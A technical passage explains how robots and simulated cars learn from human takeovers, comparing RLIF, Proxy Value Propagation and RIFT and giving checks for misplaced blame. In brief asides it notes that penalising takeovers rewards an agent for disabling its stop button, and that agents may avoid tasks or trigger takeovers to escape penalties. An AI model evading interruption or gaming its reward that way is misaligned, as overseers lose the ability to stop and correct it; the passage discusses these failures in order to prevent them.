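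The labels train a critic that estimates $p(s)$, the chance of success from state $s$. A second critic learns from successful stretches, including the supervisor's, how many steps remain until the task is done. The system then copies the agent's successful steps with the weight

$$g = 1 + \tanh\big((1-p)\,A_v + p\,A_e\big)$$

where $A_v$ is how much the step raised the estimated chance of success (measured in log-odds) and $A_e$ is how much faster than expected it brought the robot toward the end of the task. When success is in doubt, the weight depends mostly on $A_v$. When success is likely, it depends mostly on $A_e$. Steps from failed runs get a weight of zero.

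The rule works equally well for any delay, because it labels no step before the takeover. In the constructed example, steps 0 to 19 get no label, so the turn toward the kerb gets no credit from a successful rescue, but it gets no blame either. The rule also leaves the good driving before the fault unlabelled.

The critic therefore has to learn about danger from runs that failed without a rescue. To provide such runs, Fang and colleagues had their operators rescue only about half of the failing runs and let the others fail. Letting runs fail is acceptable for a robot packing a pencil pouch but not for a car in traffic. If a supervisor prevents every failure, nearly all of the remaining labels are "success" and the critic has few failures to compare them with. The steps after the last takeover are also biased toward success, because the supervisor would probably have taken over again if they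 had gone badly.

The method raised success rates on three two-armed tasks from 36% to 60%, 44% to 78%, and 12% to 22%. Further training brought them to 92%, 88% and 38%. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of the labeling rule, because the method without it also weighted the steps differently. The researchers report that the operator who took over also completed the task, which would leave no later steps to label in those runs. The rule may therefore have worked mainly by excluding rescued runs. The researchers also warn that the rule depends on a reliable record of when control switched.

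### Proxy Value Propagation

After their experiment with a +1 reward failed, Peng and colleagues dropped rewards altogether and set the values directly. At every step of a takeover, the log holds the human's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the agent would have taken. Their method, Proxy Value Propagation, trains the critic to give the first a value of +1 and the second a value of −1:

$$J_{\text{PV}} = \big(Q(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2$$

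This solves the problem of the missing next state, because the labels don't depend on what would have happened next. A second loss, with no reward in it, carries the values to the rest of the log:

$$J_{\text{TD}} = \big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)^2$$

The agent's last action before the takeover gets no label of its own. In the car example, this is step 19, and its value comes entirely from the second loss. The best action at step 20 is the supervisor's, which has a value of 1, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the critic moves step 19 toward

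$$0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$$

In the same way, turning toward the kerb at step 0 gets a value of $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. Although the method uses no reward, it credits the mistake for the rescue that followed.

In practice, the sign of the value passed back to step 19 can change during training. For steering and other continuous controls, Peng and colleagues build on an algorithm called TD3, which uses the value of the policy's own next action instead of the maximum value. While the policy still prefers the action that the supervisor rejected, the value at step 20 is −1 and the value at step 19 moves toward −0.99. After the policy has learned the supervisor's action, the value at step 19 moves toward +0.99. The agent is therefore blamed for reaching the kerb until it learns how to get away, and is credited for reaching it after that.

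Whether this makes the car turn toward the kerb depends on the value of holding the wheel straight. If the supervisor has also driven on the normal course, going straight leads to states with values near 1, and the turn has no advantage. Otherwise, the turn may be assigned a higher value. Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first one or two runs entirely themselves, which would supply the values near 1 for normal driving.

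In the constructed example, the car is already steering away from the kerb at step 20, so its proposed action is close to the supervisor's. The critic has to value one at +1 and the other at −1, and if it can't distinguish them, the loss is lowest when it gives both a value of 0.

Despite this, the method worked well in simulated driving. With a keyboard as the control device, the agent reached its destination in 86% of test runs, compared with 47% for intervention-weighted regression and 5% for HG-DAgger. Without the second loss, success fell to 22%, so carrying values to other steps helped much more than it hurt on this task. But Peng and colleagues assume that the supervisor is always attentive, and state that their method doesn't explicitly account for human delay. When takeovers are prompt, little time passes between the mistake and the rescue, so little credit is misplaced.

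### Checking a trained critic

Planted faults can be used to check whether a critic blames the right action. The action without the planted error is a reasonable stand-in for the correct one, so the critic should assign it a clearly higher value than the faulty action in the same state.

The engineer can then make the same comparison at the steps just before the takeover, when the supervisor's hand was already on the controls. The gap should be close to zero there. If the critic assigns a higher value to drifting than to correcting, it is probably treating the supervisor's decision as a result of the correction, and the engineer should move the penalty earlier or add history. If steps that lead into takeovers have higher values than ordinary good driving, credit from the rescue has probably leaked back to them.

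Training several critics on the same log also helps. If their value estimates for the correct action differ by more than the gap, the log probably has too few examples of that action, and the gap is mostly guesswork.

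## Wrong avoidance learned from misplaced blame

A misplaced penalty still lowers the value of the steps it is applied to, so training moves the agent away from them. What the agent learns to avoid depends on what the penalized steps have in common, which may be a place, an action or the task itself. Meanwhile, the agent may keep the fault that caused the takeovers.

### Avoiding the place

At 10 meters a second, the car in the constructed example covers 20 meters between the fault and the takeover. If it usually makes its wrong turn at the same bend, the takeovers will cluster 20 meters further on, perhaps beside a bus stop that has nothing to do with them. A critic that recognizes the bus stop more easily than a small error in heading will give the bus stop a low value, and the agent will learn to stop short of it or take another route.

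Suppose the car passes the bus stop 40 times. Ten of these passes follow a wrong turn, and nine of the ten end in a takeover. Only one of the other 30 passes does. An engineer who maps takeovers by location sees only the overall rate of 25%, and not that the rate is 90% after a wrong turn and 3% otherwise.

An agent can learn to avoid a place where people take over from it, even if the takeover carries no penalty. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how to stop agents from learning to prevent or seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields an average of 0.5, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside.

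Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, which updates from the best available next action rather than the one the agent takes, meets their definition of safe interruptibility. But methods that penalize takeovers make avoiding interruptions the goal, which brings back the incentive Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove. Under such a penalty, an agent that found a way to disable the stop button would score better.

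Deleting the interrupted runs from the log doesn't solve the problem and can reverse it. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with 100 runs on each of two routes. On the first, 50 runs arrive and 50 end in a takeover. On the second, 80 arrive and 20 fail without a takeover. After the deletion, the first route has 50 arrivals in 50 runs and the second still has 80 in 100, so the agent prefers the first and causes more takeovers than before.

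### Avoiding the recovery

In the constructed example, a penalty just before the takeover discourages the car from steering away from the kerb. Such a penalty can discourage any cautious action that an agent takes once in trouble, such as braking for an obstacle. The obstacle prompts both the braking and the takeover, so the two occur together even though the braking is right.

This lesson can reinforce itself. An agent that has stopped correcting its drifts needs a takeover every time it drifts, so later rounds contain no runs in which it recovered alone. Such runs are the best evidence that the correction works. A supervisor who starts stepping in sooner also removes them.

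Adding more recoveries to the training data can also make a robot perform worse. Fang and colleagues trained one robot on an equal mix of demonstrations and takeovers. On two of their three tasks, it did worse than a robot trained only on the demonstrations. They attribute this to a bias toward the states in which people had stepped in.

### Avoiding the task

RLIF gives no reward for the task, so an agent that never attempts it can get a perfect score. Suppose that an attempt ends in a takeover with probability $p$, that success earns a reward $R$, and that doing nothing never prompts a takeover. With a penalty of 1, an attempt is worth making only if

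$$R(1-p) > p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For an attempt to be better than doing nothing, $R$ has to be more than 0.43 if 30% of attempts end in a takeover, and more than 9 if 90% do. With RLIF, $R$ is zero, so any risk of a takeover makes doing nothing the better choice.

Misplaced blame makes this worse because it penalizes ordinary actions that a successful attempt also needs. A learned cost can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues note that setting costs too high makes their agent overly conservative.

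The supervisor also affects how attractive idleness is to an agent. The people in the *Q-OIL* study tended to step in when progress stalled, which would penalize an agent for waiting. A supervisor who steps in only to prevent crashes would let it wait indefinitely.

### Keeping the fault

A fault that comes before the window gets a "good" label. Zhu and colleagues give this as the reason Expert Intervention Learning fails on Highway. If the same early wrong turn causes 100 takeovers, the log contains 100 examples of it labeled "good", so more supervision makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

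A short window can also mark the recovery as bad, as the five-step window does in the constructed example. An agent that learns both lessons is worse than one that learns either alone, because it enters bad situations and doesn't recover from them.

Repairing only the last stage of a task leaves an earlier fault in place, as it did with the tool-hanging programs in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*. Feedback on intermediate stages was less useful there when the final state already showed what had gone wrong. Before paying for detailed annotation, an engineer can therefore check whether the cause is visible at the takeover.

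### RIFT and the lander that stayed in the air

*Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) starts from the view that avoiding takeovers is necessary to do a task well but often not sufficient. A supervisor may stop a robot that is about to hit a wall but tolerate one that has taken a wrong path or got stuck. In the paper's experiments, the supervisor only presses a stop button, so the log contains no demonstration of what to do instead.

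Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), gets the missing information from an earlier policy $\pi_0$, which might come from copying an expert or from training in a simulator. The new policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r_t - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is −1 if the supervisor stops the agent and 0 otherwise. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' choices differ in a state. The number $\omega$ sets how much that difference costs. With $\omega = 0$, the objective is the same as RLIF's.

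Most of the tests use the simulated lunar lander mentioned in the previous section. The supervisor is a program with its own well-trained policy $\pi^*$ and value function $Q^*$. It stops the lander when

$$Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a) > B$$

A larger $B$ makes the supervisor more lenient. In the main comparison, the earlier policy landed successfully about half the time. RIFT raised the success rate with both strict and lenient supervisors, and its advantage over RLIF was largest when the supervisor was lenient.

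The researchers also tried simple rules that are easier to interpret, such as stopping the lander when its vertical speed left the range seen in expert flights. Agents trained with either method learned to avoid being stopped. The RLIF agents did so by staying away from the ground, while the RIFT agents landed, though some crashed under rules about horizontal movement because those rules didn't cover hitting the ground. In another task, which involved making a simulated animal run, the RLIF agent bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

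In the test most relevant to late takeovers, the researchers delayed the stop by a fixed number of steps. The table shows success rates with 95% confidence intervals:

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.39 ± 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
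| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |

RLIF's decline is uneven, with higher success at 12 steps than at 8, but the intervals from 4 to 20 steps overlap so much that the order within that range means little. The collapse at 32 steps is clear. The simulator runs at 50 steps a second, so 32 steps is 0.64 seconds, much shorter than most of the human delays described earlier.

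The collapse may occur because a lander in trouble crashes before a late stop arrives, and so doesn't receive the penalty. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. Discounting doesn't explain the collapse, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a penalty keeps 72% of its size over 32 steps.

RIFT's results are so close to perfect that they don't show how much delay it can tolerate. The delay was also the same for every fault, while people's delays vary. Training took 2.5 million steps, or about 14 hours of simulated flight, which is a long time for a person to supervise.

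Pronovost and colleagues also tested supervisor errors, both missed stops and needless ones. When the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that deserved a stop, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time. Needless stops did more harm, because each one ends the run and hides what would have come next. When 90% of good runs would have been stopped needlessly, RIFT succeeded 91% of the time and RLIF 67%. At 99%, RIFT succeeded 61% of the time and RLIF 59%.

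### Why an earlier policy protects against misplaced blame

Penalizing departures from a competent earlier policy discourages large or lasting changes in behavior. In the experiments, the penalty at each step was roughly 0.2 times the squared distance between the new action and the earlier policy's action. Suppose that hovering forever means changing the engine setting by 0.5 at every step. The penalty is then 0.05 per step, for a discounted total of 5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while avoiding a stop gains the agent at most 1. A gentler landing that needs the same change for only 10 steps has a total penalty of about 0.5, so the agent gains from landing gently but not from hovering.

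Small errors in the critic also do less damage. In the previous section, a critic without the supervisor's decision as an input valued drifting 0.06 above steering back, at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the car steered back at −0.42, changing that to 0 gains 0.06 at a squared distance of 0.18. At the fault, the car steered +0.18 when 0 was right, and changing that gains 0.83 at a squared distance of only 0.03. If we compare the gain at a single step with the squared distance times its multiplier, any multiplier between about 0.3 and 26 removes the fault and keeps the recovery.

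The published multiplier of 0.2 would be slightly too weak here. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the safe range shrinks to between about 2 and 4, because the false preference is larger and the penalty at the fault is smaller. The protection therefore depends on the real blame being larger than the misplaced blame, relative to the change of action each requires.

Pronovost and colleagues also derive a condition for when a penalty helps. Let $\Psi$ measure how far the agent's choices are from an expert's in the states that the expert visits. A small change in the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ changes $\Psi$ by

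$$\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial r(s,a)} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mu_{\text{agent}}(s,a) - \mu_{\text{expert}}(s,a)\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is how often each of them takes that action in that state, with later steps counting less, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. A penalty therefore helps if it falls on things that the agent does more often than the expert.

This suggests why a late penalty can still be useful. If the agent spends 6% of its time near the kerb and the expert spends 1%, a penalty there makes the agent behave more like the expert, even if the penalty comes two seconds after the fault. If both pass the bus stop equally often, the agent learns nothing useful from a penalty there. But $\Psi$ counts only states that the expert visits, and an expert is rarely near the kerb, so an agent could forget how to recover with almost no effect on $\Psi$.

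The same term also protects faults that come from the earlier policy. With a multiplier of 5, correcting a steering error of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.25 per step, more than the whole penalty for a takeover, so the agent keeps the error. If the earlier policy gives the right action zero probability, the penalty for choosing it is infinite. When the researchers set $\omega$ to 100, the lander stayed close to its earlier policy and didn't improve. The best value of $\omega$ was higher when the stops were less informative, but values within about a factor of 10 of the best worked nearly as well.

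They also constructed a case in which RIFT doesn't help. They trained an earlier policy from scratch on the takeover penalty alone until it succeeded about half the time, as the one in the main comparison did. Starting from this policy, RIFT did no better than RLIF, because the policy contained only what it had already learned from the takeovers. When they used a randomly initialized policy instead, RIFT did worse than RLIF.

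An engineer should therefore not expect protection from an earlier version trained only to avoid takeovers. The published algorithm also measures each round's changes from the latest policy, so if misplaced blame changes the policy in one round, the next round will discourage undoing that change. Keeping the original policy as the reference avoids this but makes large improvements harder to achieve.

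### Ending a run and cutting it off

Marking a takeover as the end of the run can teach avoidance by itself, as it did with the lunar lander in the previous section. Pronovost and colleagues point out that the agent then loses every later reward, and this loss can outweigh the takeover penalty.

Suppose ordinary driving earns 0.1 a step, which is worth 10 in total at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the takeover ends the run, the last action before it is worth

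$$0.1 - 1 = -0.9$$

which is 10.9 below ordinary driving. The intended penalty was 1.

If each step instead carries a penalty of 0.1, to encourage speed, continuing to drive is worth −10. The last action before a takeover is worth only −1.1, so the agent can escape further step penalties by triggering a takeover. The same setting can therefore teach an agent either to avoid takeovers regardless of the consequences or to seek them.

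The remedy is to treat the takeover as cutting the run off, so that the critic still counts the estimated value of the next state $s'$:

$$\text{ended: } r \qquad\qquad \text{cut off: } r + \gamma V(s')$$

In the first example, the last action is then worth $0.1 - 1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 9.0$, which is 1 below ordinary driving. A crash or a completed task should still count as a real end. Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, has separate flags for real ends and other interruptions, so the engineer only has to set the right one.

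The estimate $V(s')$ can be poor because the agent never continues from the state in which the supervisor stops it. If the supervisor keeps driving after the takeover, logging those steps gives the critic some evidence about what follows that state.

To test for this problem, an engineer can set every takeover penalty to zero and retrain. The policy should then hardly change.

### Checking a trained agent

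In the following invented case, an engineer has trained the car from the constructed example for six rounds, and takeovers have become rare.

The first check is to test the agent without a supervisor, in a simulator or on a closed track, and to plot its success beside its takeover rate. Pronovost and colleagues measured both in this way. The engineer runs 100 tests of each kind for each policy:

| Policy | Supervised runs with a takeover | Unsupervised: arrived | Unsupervised: crashed or left the road | Unsupervised: ran out of time |
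|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 52% | 40% | 8% |
| After round 3 | 28% | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| After round 6 | 9% | 41% | 12% | 47% |

Up to round 3, takeovers fell and arrivals rose, as they should. By round 6, both had fallen, and nearly half of the runs ended with the car still on the road when time ran out. The car had learned to avoid the task, or a place on the way. With 100 runs in each round, the drop in arrivals from 68% to 41% has a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. With 20 runs in each round, the margin would be about 30 points, too wide to be sure that arrivals had dropped.

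The takeover rate can fall because supervisors have come to trust the agent and step in less, even if the agent has not improved. The same people should therefore apply the same standard for taking over in every round.

To find out what the critic has learned, the engineer restores states from before a takeover, tries a different action in each and lets the run continue. This requires a simulator and a substitute supervisor who doesn't call off a takeover after deciding on it. With a penalty of −1 and a discount factor close to 1, the critic's gap between two actions should be close to the difference in their takeover rates. The table shows rates from 50 runs for each action:

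| Restored step | Logged action | Takeovers after it | Other action | Takeovers after it | Real difference | Critic's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Drive straight | 88% | Slow down a little | 86% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0 | Turn toward the kerb | 90% | Hold straight | 12% | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 10 | Hold the drift | 90% | Steer back | 20% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 17 | Steer back | 90% | Hold the drift | 92% | −0.02 | 0.45 |

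The runs show that the turn at step 0 and the drift at step 10 led to the takeover. The critic puts the most blame on step 17, when the car was steering correctly and neither action could have prevented the takeover.

If the timing of the penalty is the problem, moving it should help. The engineer moves every penalty earlier by a fixed number of steps, retrains from the same starting policy and tests again without a supervisor:

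| Penalty moved earlier by | 0 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 41% | 46% | 66% | 69% | 57% | 40% |

The peak at 10 to 15 steps suggests that the original penalties came too late. Success falls again once the penalty comes before many of the faults. Each setting needs several training runs because chance alone could produce differences this large. In the lander experiment, RLIF's intervals often extended 20 points or more in either direction. The engineer should also confirm the best setting on new tests, since the highest of six results is partly due to luck.

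A flat row would mean either that timing doesn't matter on this task or that something else, such as expert demonstrations or a strong pull toward an earlier policy, accounts for most of the performance. RIFT's steady 0.99 under delay is an example. Retraining with the penalties at random times is a useful control, because if random times work as well as the logged ones, the agent is learning nothing from when the supervisor stepped in.

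The last check is to see which actions have become less likely. The engineer runs the old and new policies on the same recorded states and compares the probabilities they give to each action:

| Situation | Action | Before training | After round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On course at the bend | Turn toward the kerb | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Drifting near the kerb | Steer back | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Approaching the bus stop on course | Drive past | 0.95 | 0.60 |

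The fault is almost as likely as before, but the car has become much less likely to recover or to pass the bus stop. For steering and other continuous controls, the engineer can compare average actions instead. Including states from runs without takeovers helps, because wrong avoidance of a place is easiest to see where nothing had gone wrong.

In this case, the engineer should discard the round 6 policy and retrain with the penalties placed 10 to 15 steps earlier. A reward for arriving would discourage the new policy from stopping short of the bus stop. If the engineer also wants to keep the new policy close to an earlier one, the round 3 policy is a reasonable candidate, as long as it passes the same probability check. If the round 3 policy already steers back less often than the original policy did, staying close to it would preserve that mistake.
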